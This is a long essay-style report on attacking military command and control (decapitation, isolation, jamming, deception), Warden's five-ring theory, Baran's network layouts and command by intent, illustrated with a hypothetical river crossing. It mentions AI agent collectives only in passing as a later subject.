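# Attacking Command and Control to Break Up a Coordinated Force, from Armies to AI Collectives

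## What command and control is and how it is attacked

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and communications by which a force decides what to do and gets its members to do it. In most fighting, each side tries to kill the other's soldiers, wreck their equipment and take their ground. Some military thinkers have preferred to attack the enemy's command and control, by killing leaders, cutting or jamming communications, sending false orders or destroying headquarters. If this works, the enemy's soldiers are still armed but can no longer act as an organized force, and the attacker can win with far smaller losses. In 1918 the British officer J.F.C. Fuller proposed destroying the enemy's command before attacking his troops, so that the troops would already be in disorder when the attack came. *Joint Doctrine for Command and Control Warfare (C2W)* (1996), the Joint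 Chiefs of Staff publication that made such attacks a standard part of American planning, opens its first chapter with a passage from Fuller's memorandum.

The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) gives the official American definition, in which command and control means that a formally appointed commander uses authority to direct the forces placed under him or her. By this definition, a group without a commander has no command and control to attack. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) applies the term much more broadly, to any system of interacting parts, including sports teams and living organisms. Comparing an army with a network of infected computers or a group of AI agents requires this broader definition. All three are collectives, meaning groups of many members acting toward a common aim. An attacker tries to reduce their coherence, the degree to which the members' actions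 fit one another and that aim.

### Three battalions and a river

Suppose a brigade has three battalions of several hundred soldiers each, and all three must cross a river at five in the morning. The defenders on the far bank have one reserve force, which can meet only one battalion if all three cross together but can meet each in turn if they cross an hour apart. Brigade headquarters is a few miles back, with a commander, a staff, maps and radios.

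At two o'clock the middle battalion reports that rain has flooded its ford. The staff finds another ford a mile upstream, an hour's march away in the dark. The commander decides to send the middle battalion there and delay the whole crossing until six. Headquarters sends the new order to all three battalions and the artillery. At half past four the north battalion reports that the middle battalion's trucks have blocked the road they now share, and headquarters reroutes the trucks.

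That is the whole cycle of gathering reports, deciding, giving orders and correcting them. The Marine Corps teaches it as a loop of observation, orientation, decision and action, a model from the American air force colonel John Boyd. In the Marines' account, command is the exercise of authority and control is the feedback that comes back up, so the report about the ford is as much a part of control as the order given in response. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* instead defines control as the authority to employ forces. The feedback sense is more useful for understanding attacks, because an attacker who cannot affect a commander's authority may still be able to stop the reports.

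Each battalion needs an hour, a place and a purpose from headquarters, and it needs to know what its neighbors will do and what they have been told. The north battalion has to know where the middle battalion will be, or it may shoot at its own side in the dark. The south battalion has to know that the other two have also heard about the change to six o'clock. If the new order reaches only the south battalion, the north battalion crosses alone at five, which is worse than if the order had reached nobody. Headquarters needs accurate reports in time to act on them, because a report about a ford is of little use after the crossing. Fuller, whom the U.S. Army quotes, warned that when news from the front stops reaching the people planning behind it, two battles take place, a mythical one at headquarters and a real one at the front.

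### Four forms of attack

Decapitation is killing, capturing or disabling the leaders or coordinators of a collective. If an enemy patrol shoots a brigade commander, for example, the staff still has its radios, maps and reports. The harm depends on whether a deputy can take over before the next decision is due and whether the battalions accept the deputy's orders.

Physically destroying a headquarters need not harm the commander, because commanders often go forward during a battle. In the short story that opens the U.S. Marine Corps's manual, the command post is the last place a general expects to find his division commander. A commander who is away when a rocket hits the command post survives, but loses the staff, the maps and most of the means of finding out what is going on. The Joint Chiefs of Staff observe that an attacker may find it easier to destroy what supports a commander than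 to reach the commander. One missile can do both, in which case nobody can tell afterwards which loss harmed the force.

The third form, isolation, cuts the links between members, or between members and their leaders, without killing anyone or destroying a headquarters. An attacker can cut a cable, destroy a relay station or catch the couriers. An attacker can also jam a link by transmitting interference so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal meant for it. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-12.3* (2023) illustrates jamming with the link between an enemy command post and its companies, the units just below a battalion.

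Isolation is complete only if it covers every channel that people could use. The Joint Chiefs reprint a story about the British airborne division that landed at Arnhem in the Netherlands in 1944 with the wrong crystals for its radios. The division could not reach the relief column a few miles away at Nijmegen. The Dutch resistance in the two towns was talking by ordinary telephone, but no paratrooper thought to ask a resident to make a call. The story comes from a 1995 speech by the politician Newt Gingrich and is better as an illustration than as history. It illustrates how a force can remain cut off when a link exists, because the people who need the link don't know about it.

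Corruption, the last form, leaves the links open and feeds false messages or false members into them. The south battalion hears a confident voice on the right frequency moving the crossing to seven. An older U.S. Army manual, *FM 24-33*, calls the radio version "intrusion" and defines it as putting signals into a transmission path to deceive or confuse operators. Corruption conflicts with the other forms, because a battalion must be able to receive messages to be deceived by false ones. The Allies faced this choice before the Normandy landings of 1944. In the account that the Joint Chiefs reproduce, they destroyed German coastal radars in a calculated pattern and deliberately left some working near Calais. On the night of the operation, they jammed the remaining radars but left gaps, through which the operators watched a fake fleet of small boats approach at the speed of an invasion force.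 The deception confused the Germans for several hours. A total blackout would have alerted them that something was coming without indicating where, which was less useful to the Allies than misleading them about the location.

The Joint Chiefs divide command and control warfare by tool, into psychological operations, deception, secrecy about one's own plans, electronic warfare and physical destruction. This helps a staff assign the work, but it is less useful for predicting the effect on the target, because electronic warfare alone can silence a radio, deceive its operator or guide a missile to its antenna.

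The timing of an attack matters about as much as its form. An enemy with time, people and spare equipment rebuilds, so the Joint Chiefs advise striking a target just before the enemy needs it. They treat damage as temporary unless the enemy cannot replace what was lost, and they expect to strike again. In the river example, if the rocket lands at noon the day before, the brigade's deputy has all night to set up somewhere else. If it lands at a quarter to six, the orders have been delivered and the soldiers are already at the water, so the strike changes little until something goes wrong on the far bank. The worst time for the brigade is half past one, when the order for five o'clock is out, the ford is about to flood, and the strike leaves nobody to change the plan.

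### Centralized, decentralized and distributed structures

The rocket's effect also depends on who can communicate with whom. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, asked how several hundred communications stations could keep communicating after an attack on the United States, and compared three layouts. In a centralized network, or star, every station connects only to one hub. A decentralized network joins several stars into a larger one, so losing a hub splits it into clusters. In a distributed network, or mesh, each station connects to several neighbors, and messages travel along whatever routes survive, with no central point directing them.

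Baran measured a network's survivability by the share of its original stations that survive and remain connected to the largest surviving group. The same measure can be applied to the brigade when its headquarters is destroyed. Before the attack, the brigade has thirteen stations, counting its headquarters and the command post and three companies in each of its three battalions.

- If all twelve others could talk only to headquarters, each is now alone, and the largest group is one station in thirteen, or 8 percent.
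- If companies talk to their battalion and battalions to headquarters, three clusters of four remain, and the score is 31 percent.
- If every station also has links to its neighbors, the other twelve can all still reach one another, and the score is 92 percent.

Real armies mostly look like the middle case because one person can effectively command only a few direct subordinates. The U.S. Marine Corps estimates the number at three to seven, so a headquarters with twelve would have trouble even in peacetime. Adding a layer of command reduces the number each commander must direct, but each layer slows the messages that pass through it.

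Baran's score measures only the communication network, and authority can be distributed differently. A single commander may make all the decisions for a brigade whose network is highly distributed. If a sniper shot that commander, the twelve remaining stations could still discuss the flooded ford, but none of them would have the authority to change the planned hour. Command by intent, in which a commander tells subordinates the purpose and leaves the method to them, is an attempt to distribute authority as well.

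Armies have reasons not to delegate every decision. When German armored columns drove through the Ardennes forest toward the river Meuse in May 1940, they moved on interlocking timetables along a few narrow roads, and a unit that improvised held up everyone behind it. By the U.S. Army's account, their commander, General von Kleist, blamed the second day's trouble on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with death. Once the columns reached the river, the same army expected its officers to cross as fast as they could and to use their own judgment about how. A force needs more central control when its members' tasks interlock more tightly, and it is then more exposed to a strike on the center.

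### Four results that look alike

Accounts of attacks like the rocket at half past one, the worst case described earlier, tend to report that the enemy was "paralyzed" or that it "fought on". Neither phrase is precise enough, because at least four things can happen.

| Result | What the battalions do | What happens about the flooded ford |
|---|---|---|
| The force collapses | Soldiers scatter, surrender or sit idle | Nobody responds |
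| It persists without coordination | Each battalion fights on, at an hour and place of its own choosing | The middle battalion finds another ford, and its neighbors do not know |
| It stays coordinated on the old plan | All three battalions go to the bank for five o'clock | Two battalions cross on time, counting on a third that cannot |
| It can still change its plan together | The battalions reach one another and agree who decides | All three cross at six, one of them by the new ford |

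Collapse includes what air power theorists call paralysis, in which a force still has its members and weapons but cannot use them to a purpose. Paralysis is the promised result of Colonel John Warden's theory of striking at the enemy leadership. The second result can look the same from a distance, since in both cases the force never makes its grand attack. But persistence, the members' continued action after the attack, can hurt an enemy a good deal without any coordination. In July 1943 winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers over Sicily, far from where they were supposed to land. Small groups attacked whatever German and Italian troops they came across, tore down communications lines and set up roadblocks, and the most alarmed German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. The U.S. Army tells this story to encourage initiative, so it has presumably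 picked a flattering case. Still, the case is a problem for Baran's yardstick, which counts every group cut off from the largest one as ineffective. He chose that rule as a cautious way to judge whether the survivors could still act as "a coherent entity", and it is fair for that purpose. It would be a mistake for an attacker to use it to judge whether the survivors were still dangerous.

Coordination on the old plan is the most deceptive of the four. Until something unexpected happens, such as the ford flooding, an observer on the far bank could not tell a brigade that has lost its headquarters from one that has not. IDA, an American defense research institute, makes the distinction with two historical commands. The German high command of 1914 relied on its armies sharing one picture of the battle, but no such picture formed as the fighting went on. Admiral Nelson had what IDA calls agility,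 the ability to operate successfully when circumstances change. An old plan is also useful only for a limited time. The five o'clock order can keep three battalions coordinated until five o'clock and perhaps for an hour on the far bank, after which they need a new order.

This matters for judging whether an attack has worked. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to look for sluggish and ineffective reactions as a sign of probable success. But a brigade following its old plan is also sluggish, because it does not react to anything, and it still crosses the river at five o'clock as planned.

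The rest of this report uses these four results to assess evidence from wars, police operations, experiments and machine networks. Each result needs a duration, because a force that has collapsed may have a new headquarters two hours later.

Warden wanted to attack an enemy's leadership, while Boyd preferred to destroy the connections between its many centers of strength. Most of the doctrine assumes an enemy with a chain of command, but Fadok (1995), in *John Boyd and John Warden*, forecast that networks of "semiautonomous agents" would replace hierarchies. He expected attackers to turn then from the vertical channels that carry orders to the horizontal ones through which equals cooperate. He had human organizations in mind, but collectives of AI agents now fit his description rather literally. The question is which collectives lose coherence after an attack on their command and control,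 for how long, and whether AI collectives are among them.

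## Warden's five rings and the theory of paralysis

According to The National Interest's *Germany Almost Became The Victim of the World's First Blitzkrieg*, tanks in the First World War mostly crushed barbed wire and machine gun nests so that infantry could advance a few miles. In a 1918 memorandum that became known as Plan 1919, Fuller proposed instead that fast new tanks break through the front and head for the German headquarters in the rear while aircraft bombed supply and road centers. Artillery, infantry and more tanks would then attack the front, aiming for the German guns. Fuller wanted the signal lines left intact so that the Germans would spread the bad news to one another. The war ended that November, and nobody ever tried the plan.

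Fuller wrote in 1925 that an army's strength lies in its organization, and that a brain controls this organization: "Paralyse this brain and the body ceases to operate." Fadok, who quotes the line, also reports that Fuller compared a shot through the head with the slow bleeding of many slight wounds. But an army can promote a deputy when its commander dies, whereas a body has only one brain, always in the same place, and cannot replace it.

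British and American air officers took up the idea of paralysis between the wars, but they mostly thought of factories and transport as the targets. John Warden, whose staff drafted the air campaign against Iraq in 1991, turned air power theory back toward command. As a cadet he had read Fuller's book on Alexander the Great, and according to Fadok it convinced him that the way to beat an army was to attack its command.

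### Command as a center of gravity

In *The Air Campaign* (1988), Warden took the term "center of gravity" from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who meant the hub of an enemy's power and movement. Warden used it for the point where the enemy is most vulnerable and an attack is most likely to be decisive. The two can differ, because a country may defend its hub better than anything else. In one of Warden's examples, Alexander could not beat the Persian fleet at sea, so he marched along the Mediterranean coast and captured its bases. Persian sea power collapsed without Alexander winning a naval battle.

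Warden counted command as a center of gravity, worth attacking whenever it can be reached, but in 1988 he was cautious about what such attacks would achieve. When a king died on an ancient battlefield, both armies knew at once and his side lost. A modern staff can keep operations going along broad lines without its commander, so Warden thought the staff system mattered more than the commander, unless the commander was especially brilliant or stupid. Staffs work in protected buildings far behind the front, and other officers can replace those who die.

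He therefore divided command into three targets: incoming information, decisions, and outgoing communications. Decisions matter most and are the hardest to reach. The harm an attack does depends on the tempo of the fighting. When both sides move slowly and methodically, lower units need little guidance and can carry on for some time with none, but when either side moves fast, even a slight disturbance in command can be catastrophic. On this account, as in the river example, an attack on command does little until something forces a new decision.

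In Warden's best example, the attackers also forced the enemy's decisions. In 1982 Israel attacked Syrian air defenses in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Drones that looked like fighters on radar drew the Syrians into firing missiles at them. Israeli forces then hit the radars, and when Syrian fighters took off, the Israelis jammed the voice and data links their pilots relied on. The pilots fought alone against larger, well-directed groups. In a week Syria lost 85 fighters and 29 missile batteries, while Israel lost two or three aircraft, all to fire from the ground. The Israelis combined deception, destruction and jamming with a very good air force, so nobody can say how much the jamming contributed. Warden wrote that he knew of no really good example of a theater-wide attack on communications alone.

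### The five rings

*The Air Campaign* told commanders to find centers of gravity without explaining how. In late 1988, Warden worked out a method based on five concentric circles. He published it in the article "The Enemy as a System" (1995) and in an essay for Schneider and Grinter's *Battlefield of the Future*. He argued that every organization has the same five parts, which he ranked from the center outward.

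| Ring | What it does | In a human body | In a state | In a drug cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Directs the whole | Brain, eyes, nerves | Government and its communications | The leader and the leader's communications |
| System essentials | Supply and convert energy | Food, oxygen, vital organs | Electricity, oil, food, money | Coca and the means of processing it |
| Infrastructure | Ties the parts together | Blood vessels, bones, muscles | Roads, airfields, factories | Roads, air routes, sea lanes |
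| Population | Does the work | Cells | People | Growers, processors, distributors |
| Fielded forces | Protect the rest | White blood cells | Military, police, firefighters | Street soldiers |

The rings repeat at smaller scales because each part is itself an organization. Suppose a planner decides that a country's most important system essential is electricity. The power company has its own five rings, with a control room at the center, then fuel and generation, transmission lines, workers, and repair crews on the outside. The planner can break down the control room the same way, and Warden thought the method worked down to the individual soldier. He started at the top because nobody can learn everything about a country. A planner with a half-filled diagram knows what to look for next, and can stop on reaching something that aircraft can hit.

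Warden put leadership first for two reasons. The head of a cartel can change what the whole cartel does, which a street soldier has almost no power to do. And an attacker goes to war to make the enemy agree to something, and only the leader can agree to it. Warden put armies in the outermost ring because he saw them as a shield. He thought fighting them was at best a means to an end and at worst a complete waste. He still held this view in 2011, when he complained in *Strategy and Airpower* that land operations had so dominated the study of war that people defined war as the clash of armies.

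An attacker can use the rings to make resistance increasingly damaging until the leader gives in, or to cause paralysis, which makes resistance physically impossible whatever the leader wants. Warden also mentions total destruction, but drops it as rare, difficult and morally fraught. To illustrate paralysis, he imagines a drug cartel whose suppliers and pushers stop hearing from headquarters. They lose their income and their protection from competitors, and before long they are looking for another cartel or another line of work. If the attacker cannot find the drug lord, wrecking the cartel's finances may have much the same effect.

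This example is unusually favorable to the theory because pushers work for pay and have no reason to keep selling for an employer who has vanished. Guerrillas who believe in their cause might keep fighting for years after losing their leaders, and infected computers operate without pay.

### Why Warden wanted everything hit at once

Warden used the term "parallel attack" for hitting so many vital targets at nearly the same time that the enemy can neither defend nor repair them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Firing for Effects* explains the name with electric circuits. In a series circuit, the current must pass through each bulb before it can light the next, while in a parallel circuit one switch lights them all. Older bombing campaigns ran in series because bombers missed so often, and needed so many other aircraft with them to get through the defenses, that an air force could attack only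 one or two places at a time. The defender could send all its fighters and repair crews there.

Suppose a country has 100 vital sites and enough crews to repair five a day. If an attacker hits five a day for twenty days, each site is back in service a day after it is hit, and no more than 5 percent are ever out of action at once. If the attacker hits all 100 on the first night, half are still out after ten days. With the same number of bombs, the slow campaign causes a total of 100 site-days out of action and the fast one causes 1,050.

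The true gap could be larger, because repair crews also need telephones, roads and electricity. It could also be smaller, because a sensible defender repairs the most important sites first and finds ways to manage without the others. In this example everything works again after twenty days unless the attacker strikes again, so a parallel attack is useful only if the attacker can make use of that time.

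### The formula

Fadok gives Warden's formula from a 1993 draft of "The Enemy as a System":

combat effectiveness = physical strength × moral strength

Moral strength here means morale, the will to fight. Since physical strength is multiplied by morale, an enemy with no physical strength has no combat effectiveness, even with morale at 100 percent. Warden inferred that an attacker can concentrate on physical targets and ignore morale.

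The formula doesn't by itself support Warden's preference for physical targets, because driving morale to zero would work just as well. He preferred them because he thought a planner could in principle know everything about an enemy's physical side, whereas he knew "almost nothing" about morale. That is a reasonable ground for choosing targets, but it doesn't make morale unimportant. An attacker who destroys 80 percent of a determined enemy's strength still faces the other 20 percent, and the formula gives that enemy the same score as an intact army whose morale has fallen to a fifth. Fadok points out that driving physical strength to zero would be annihilation, which Warden had already rejected. *Warden Vs Pape* (Bence, 2000) cites North Vietnam, which won despite enormous physical damage.

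The formula also has no term for organization. A paralyzed force still has its soldiers and weapons, and may still have its courage, so its product would be the same as that of a fully effective force. To account for paralysis, one has to count headquarters and radios as part of physical strength, and then use the assumption from the rings that losing a few of them brings the whole figure close to zero.

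### The argument in five premises

Put together, Warden's case for attacking leadership runs roughly like this:

1. The enemy is a system whose parts depend on one another.
2. The system depends on its center more than on any other part.
3. An attacker can find the center and hit it.
4. The attacker can do damage faster than the enemy can repair it or adapt.
5. The paralysis that follows gives the attacker the political result it wants.

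The premises form a chain, so the case for going after leaders is only as strong as the weakest of them.

Warden's claim that the enemy is some sort of system is the easiest to accept. The political scientist Eliot Cohen, whom Fadok quotes, complained that such analysis treats the enemy as "a passive collection of targets" and assumes that it resembles us. Warden replied that the basic diagram is only a starting point, and that breaking the rings down shows what is distinctive about a given society. His reply is fair, but a planner can always find something to write in each of five circles, so the fact that the diagram fits a state, a cartel and a human body is no evidence that all three fail in the same way.

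### Finding the center

The political scientist Robert Pape made the best-known case against decapitation in *Bombing to Win* (1996). His first objection is that leaders are hard to find because they move and hide, and bombers need to know where a person will be when the bomb lands. Warden had made a similar point about modern headquarters in 1988.

Warden replies that the attacker need not kill anyone. Keeping the leadership from gathering, processing and using information paralyzes the system at the top, even if the leader is safe in a bunker. If that fails, the planner targets the next ring out. Warden gives the example of General Patton's Third Army in 1944, whose advance the Germans could have stopped by depriving Patton of information or, if they could not manage that, by cutting off his fuel.

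The reply meets the objection, but it also changes the theory. An army without fuel slows down, but its commander can still choose a defensive position and order everyone into it. In terms of the river crossing, the army can still change its plan together. Cutting off supplies is a good way to fight a war, and people did it long before Warden proposed the five rings.

### Repair, adaptation and deception

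Fadok objects to parallel attack mainly because it assumes an enemy who does not respond. Clausewitz saw war as continuous interaction between opponents, full of accidents and delays that he called friction. Warden answered in an interview that action, reaction and friction all came from serial war with inaccurate weapons, and that fast enough attacks would eliminate them. Fadok finds this hard to imagine in any real war, and his argument is stronger. Strikes may well destroy buildings faster than an enemy can repair them, but the enemy can respond in other ways.

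Warden's own book describes how German aircraft destroyed one of the radar stations on which the British defense relied in August 1940, during the Battle of Britain. Without repairing the station, the British sent out false signals from the site, and the Germans, believing that the attack had failed, stopped attacking radar stations altogether. Warden drew the lesson that attackers need patience and persistence, but they also need to know what their attacks have done, and a defender can interfere with that. A defender can also adapt without repairs by changing its procedures, for instance by letting junior officers decide more for themselves.

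According to Schneider and Grinter's summary of his views, Colonel Richard Szafranski doubted that parallel attack was new, since American plans for nuclear war had long called for hitting everything at once. A later critic argues in War on the Rocks that the hope of a single decisive blow led the U.S. Air Force to neglect campaigns against supply lines, which are slow and dull but have helped win wars.

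### From paralysis to a political result

Pape also argues that killing a leader changes policy less than attackers expect, because a war supported by a country's officers, officials and public does not depend on one person. He adds that nobody can predict who will take over. The successor may be more willing to compromise, or may be a hard-liner with something to prove.

Warden's two ways of using the rings also conflict. To give in because the damage is too great, a leader has to know about the damage, and a leader who has lost communications may not. Warden admitted that this had probably happened in Iraq in 1991, when Saddam Hussein failed for several weeks to understand what the bombing was doing to him, partly because the first strikes had disrupted the channels that carried damage reports. Warden proposed that the attacker give the enemy accurate information about its losses, but a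 leader might not believe a damage report from the people bombing him.

Warden's fallback is full paralysis, after which the leader's opinion no longer matters. This works better when the attacker wants the enemy to stop doing something than when the attacker needs the enemy to act. Paralyzing a cartel is enough to stop it from selling cocaine. But for an army to withdraw from a province, somebody has to order the withdrawal and the troops have to receive the order. Similarly, a government needs a living leader to sign a ceasefire and working communications to enforce it.

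Pape preferred denial to decapitation. Denial means using air power against the enemy's military forces until the enemy can no longer get what it is fighting for. It is a demanding alternative, and Bence lists the limits that Pape himself accepted. Denial wins concessions only over territory the enemy can no longer hold, the pressure has to continue until there is a settlement, and ground troops have to occupy the land. Pape also conceded that guerrillas are largely immune to coercion.

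Bence defends Warden by combining the two theories, arguing that the losing side's leaders must still decide to stop. His example is NATO's bombing of Bosnian Serb forces in 1995, which began on August 30 with strikes on 56 targets, including command facilities, supply routes and weapons stores. NATO halted the strikes on September 14, when the Serb leadership accepted the United Nations' demands. The case shows that bombing can help bring about a settlement, but it provides little evidence about leadership as a target, because NATO hit several rings at once and Croatian and Bosnian government troops were taking Serb-held territory at the same time. West, who compares Warden with the American air theorists of the 1930s, reports that critics of both similarly complain that neither theory has produced a victory by air power alone.

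### Enemies without a fixed center

Of the theory's premises, the one that a system depends on its center matters most for decentralized collectives and is probably the weakest. Bence gives the United States as a counterexample, because its political and military leadership has plenty of backups and its officers practice command by intent. He adds that in Vietnam the decisive center was American society, whose loss of support for the war forced the troops to leave. Fadok argues more generally that a leader may decide one thing and the population or the army another.

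Warden told Fadok that planners should choose targets in the outer rings for their effect on the leader's calculations, and he did not claim that leadership is always the best physical target. But this assumes a leader whose calculations are decisive, and some opponents have no such leader or change leaders often. Szafranski thought the theory useful mainly against smaller industrialized states and doubted that it would work on terrorists or insurgents. Riggins (1995), in *Out of the Web and Into the Revolution*, examined whether the theory would hold up as states reorganized around information technology. If an enemy has many connected centers, as Boyd thought, and any of them can take over from any other, a diagram with one leader at the center is out of date as soon as the attacker strikes that leader. Fadok even allows that an enemy might be so redundant and resilient that it has no vulnerable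 center of gravity.

Warden insisted that his model covered guerrillas as well as states, because it applied to any organization that directs and sustains itself. The best version of this defense is that planners can attack something other than leaders that every member needs. A movement with no commander may still keep its money in one bank or get its weapons across one border. Unlike a leader, a bank cannot be replaced by promoting someone. This is sound advice, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a planner whose strikes fail can always conclude that they hit the wrong ring.

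Warden's more modest position in *The Air Campaign* holds up better. He wrote that against a resilient modern power "there may be no single key", and that an attacker may have to hit several carefully chosen targets. He also expected lower units to carry on without guidance as long as the fighting stayed slow. To survive the loss of its headquarters, an army therefore has to train its lower units to carry on without guidance when the fighting is fast.

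## Command by intent as protection against disruption

Armies prepare lower units to carry on without guidance partly by writing orders that put the purpose and the desired result ahead of the method. This is command by intent, which American doctrine calls mission command. The U.S. Marine Corps divides every mission into a task and the reason for it, and gives the reason more weight because events can make a task pointless while the reason still holds. If a battalion is ordered to seize a hill to keep enemy trucks off the road below, and the trucks take another road, the battalion still knows that it is supposed to stop the trucks.

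Under the U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), a commander's statement of intent can include the purpose, the key tasks and the end state. Key tasks are what the whole force must do, such as holding a piece of ground, and each is given with its reason. The end state describes the conditions the commander wants for friendly troops, the enemy, the terrain and civilians when the operation ends. The intent also sets the limits within which subordinates may improvise. The rest of the order adds the few fixed times and boundaries that keep units out of each other's way. The Army wants the statement kept to a short paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it without the written order.

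### One order written twice

Suppose the brigade at the river is ready to cross at five. Its engineers need until ten to build a bridge for the tanks, and the enemy reserve could drive down to the bank and stop them. A detailed order to the north battalion might read:

> Cross at 5:00. Take the mill road and reach the mill by 6:30. Our artillery will shell the ridge above the mill from 6:30 to 6:40. At 6:40 attack the ridge with two companies and keep the third at the mill. Hold the ridge, report, and wait for orders.

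The same order by intent might read:

> We are crossing to get our tanks onto the far bank. Until the bridge is finished at about 10:00, the brigade must keep the enemy reserve away from it. By noon I want the tanks across and the reserve cut off from the river. Cross at 5:00 and take the ridge above the mill, so the enemy cannot use the mill road. Stay off the ridge until 6:40, when our shelling ends. Stay north of the stream, because the middle battalion will be firing south of it.

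At 6:00, jamming cuts the north battalion off from everyone else. At 6:20, its scouts find the ridge empty and see the enemy reserve on a forest track north of the stream. The track bypasses the mill and leads to the bridge.

With the detailed order, the battalion reaches the mill on time, watches ten minutes of shelling hit an empty ridge, climbs it and waits while the reserve drives past. The battalion's commander may well suspect that something is wrong, but doesn't know why the brigade wanted the ridge or whether somebody else is covering the track. The short story in the Marine Corps's manual has a similar scene. A lieutenant, whose radio works throughout, reports that the hill she is about to attack is deserted. Her company insists on the scheduled shelling anyway, and her platoon then captures the empty hill.

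Because the order stated its intent, the commander knows that the ridge mattered only because of the road. The commander sends two companies to block the track, has the third wait until 6:40 to climb the ridge, and sends a runner to find the middle battalion. Brigade headquarters doesn't know about these changes, but the battalion's new actions still fit the common aim.

The example favors command by intent. If the reserve had taken the mill road as expected, both orders would have worked, and the detailed one would have required less judgment from a tired officer.

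### Why losing contact does less harm

The Marine Corps argues that command by intent is less vulnerable to disrupted communications because it needs less communication. It offers reasoning but no data, though a simple calculation supports the argument. Under detailed command, a unit that meets a surprise must report it and wait for an order before acting. If jamming blocks half of all messages at random, only a quarter of these exchanges succeed on the first try. Under command by intent, the unit acts first and reports when it can, so a blocked message keeps headquarters from learning what happened but doesn't stop the unit. The enemy also has fewer messages to intercept. An officer who knows the purpose also has some chance of spotting a false order, such as one to leave the forest track open, although a good forger would supply a plausible reason.

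Command by intent helps protect a force against decapitation because successors already know what the commander was trying to do. According to the Marine Corps Association's *implicit communications*, Admiral Nelson made only three general signals after the battle of Trafalgar began, including one that was pure encouragement and another about anchoring at the end of the day. His captains kept following his intent after he died, and won. However, they only had to fight for the rest of that afternoon and never had to agree on a new aim.

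Command by intent also lets officers keep acting when they lose contact with their commander, whereas people in many organizations wait when they can't reach their boss. The Army requires its officers to depart from their orders when the orders no longer fit the situation and they can't contact their commander. If there is time to call, they should call first. If they are unsure whether to call or to seize a passing opportunity, they should act, as long as they stay within the commander's intent.

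In the Marine Corps's story, a helicopter pilot spots an enemy column in an area planners had marked impassable. Bad weather has interfered with his radio link to the air support center all day. He lands next to the nearest friendly vehicle and tells a captain, who decides on the spot to attack the column at a crossroads. But the captain then calls his battalion, because he needs the colonel's agreement to turn the other companies around.

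### Boyd's case for shared orientation

Boyd (2018) went further than the manuals in "Organic Design for Command and Control", a briefing included in the posthumous edition of *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. He complained that the American armed forces had responded to a run of failed operations and exercises by wanting more sensors, computers and satellites, all connected to one giant system. He thought they should rely instead on people understanding each other without having to spell everything out.

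His argument depends on orientation, his word for the picture of the world through which people interpret what they see. He proposed putting people with different skills through a wide variety of situations together. They would come to trust each other and form similar pictures, so they would need fewer explicit orders to act in harmony. This would make them faster and harder for an enemy to read. Without these bonds, he argued, friction grows until it paralyzes the organization and makes it collapse. On this view, a well-bonded force that loses its radios still has the trust and similar pictures that hold it together.

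Boyd still wanted leaders to say clearly what to do, so shared orientation mostly replaces orders about how to do it. But it can't replace reports of new events. A commander who has trained with the neighboring battalion for years can predict how its officers would react to a flooded ford, but not whether the ford has flooded.

Boyd's longest historical example, which he took from the historian Martin van Creveld, also fits poorly with his argument. In the 1967 war the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish flew between his units by helicopter and had a radio network linking his three divisional commanders. His staff listened in on the divisions' communications, and officers followed two of the divisions and reported back to him. By listening to the radio himself, he once corrected what he called an "entirely false" impression of the battle at a subordinate's headquarters. If jamming had silenced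 that network, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

Greenwood and Hoffman, in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, defend Boyd but accept that he was not a professional historian and that his choice of cases was somewhat biased. They report that some scholars doubt whether ideas from fighter combat apply to whole campaigns.

### What has to be in place beforehand

The Army treats competence, trust and shared understanding as conditions for using command by intent. Competence matters because knowing why a track should be blocked doesn't much help an officer who doesn't know how to block it. Trust must be mutual. A subordinate who expects punishment for an honest mistake will wait for instructions even when the intent is clear, so the Army wants commanders to tolerate such mistakes in training.

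Armies may not command this way in practice. General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, complained in remarks published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis that soldiers preach mission command without necessarily practicing it day to day. He argued that if they were going to fight that way, they had to work that way even on administrative tasks.

A good statement of intent is also hard to write. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, the staff who train Marine commanders have seen them struggle to write one. "Defeat the enemy" states a purpose, but it would not have helped the north battalion choose between the ridge and the track.

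A commander can check whether an intent is clear by asking subordinates for their own plans. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, General Grant told General Sherman to break up the opposing Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied six days later that he would also keep that army too busy to send troops against the other Union forces. This showed Grant that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted into the overall plan.

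Such exchanges need working communications. Command by intent therefore moves much of the communication to before the fighting, when the enemy may be less able to interfere. The Army calls shared understanding "perishable", so a force that stays cut off gradually loses it.

### What a cut-off unit cannot do

By half past seven the north battalion is holding the forest track but running short of ammunition. The middle battalion has plenty, and the brigade's artillery has nothing left to shoot at. Somebody in contact with all three could fix this in a few minutes, but the north battalion's commander has no way to ask for help.

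In the Marine Corps's story, the division's staff still has to redirect intelligence collection, artillery, supplies and aircraft after the captain's attack, and eventually find a new reserve. The commander's intent is one of the few things they don't need to change.

An intent can also become outdated. Suppose that at eight the engineers find the bank too soft and move the bridge two miles south. The north battalion keeps fighting for a stretch of river that no longer matters. Knowing the purpose let it adapt when the enemy changed roads, but it cannot find out that its own side has changed the plan.

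A shared purpose also doesn't settle who does what. If the north and middle battalions both see the reserve on the track, both may rush to block it and leave the ridge open, or each may assume that the other will go. The Army tells subordinates to weigh the benefit of acting against the risk of disrupting the wider operation's coordination, but an officer without a radio has to guess at that risk. The Army lists river crossings among the operations that may need tighter central control, so the five o'clock crossing should probably still be commanded in the detailed style, even in an army that prefers command by intent.

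Cut-off units can also be hard to restrain. If the two governments agree on a ceasefire at nine, the north battalion will go on attacking, because its officers have learned to act without waiting for orders. The Marine Corps accepts that commanders who encourage initiative will be less certain of what their subordinates are doing. An attacker who isolates such a force may find that nobody can call it off.

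### Permission without purpose

A commander can also prepare for lost contact through pre-delegation, which means authorizing subordinates in advance to act if contact breaks. For example, the brigade commander might tell the north battalion that it may blow up a small bridge near the mill if it hears nothing from headquarters for thirty minutes. This resembles ordinary delegation under the Army's rules, in which commanders hand over decisions in specified areas and keep others for themselves.

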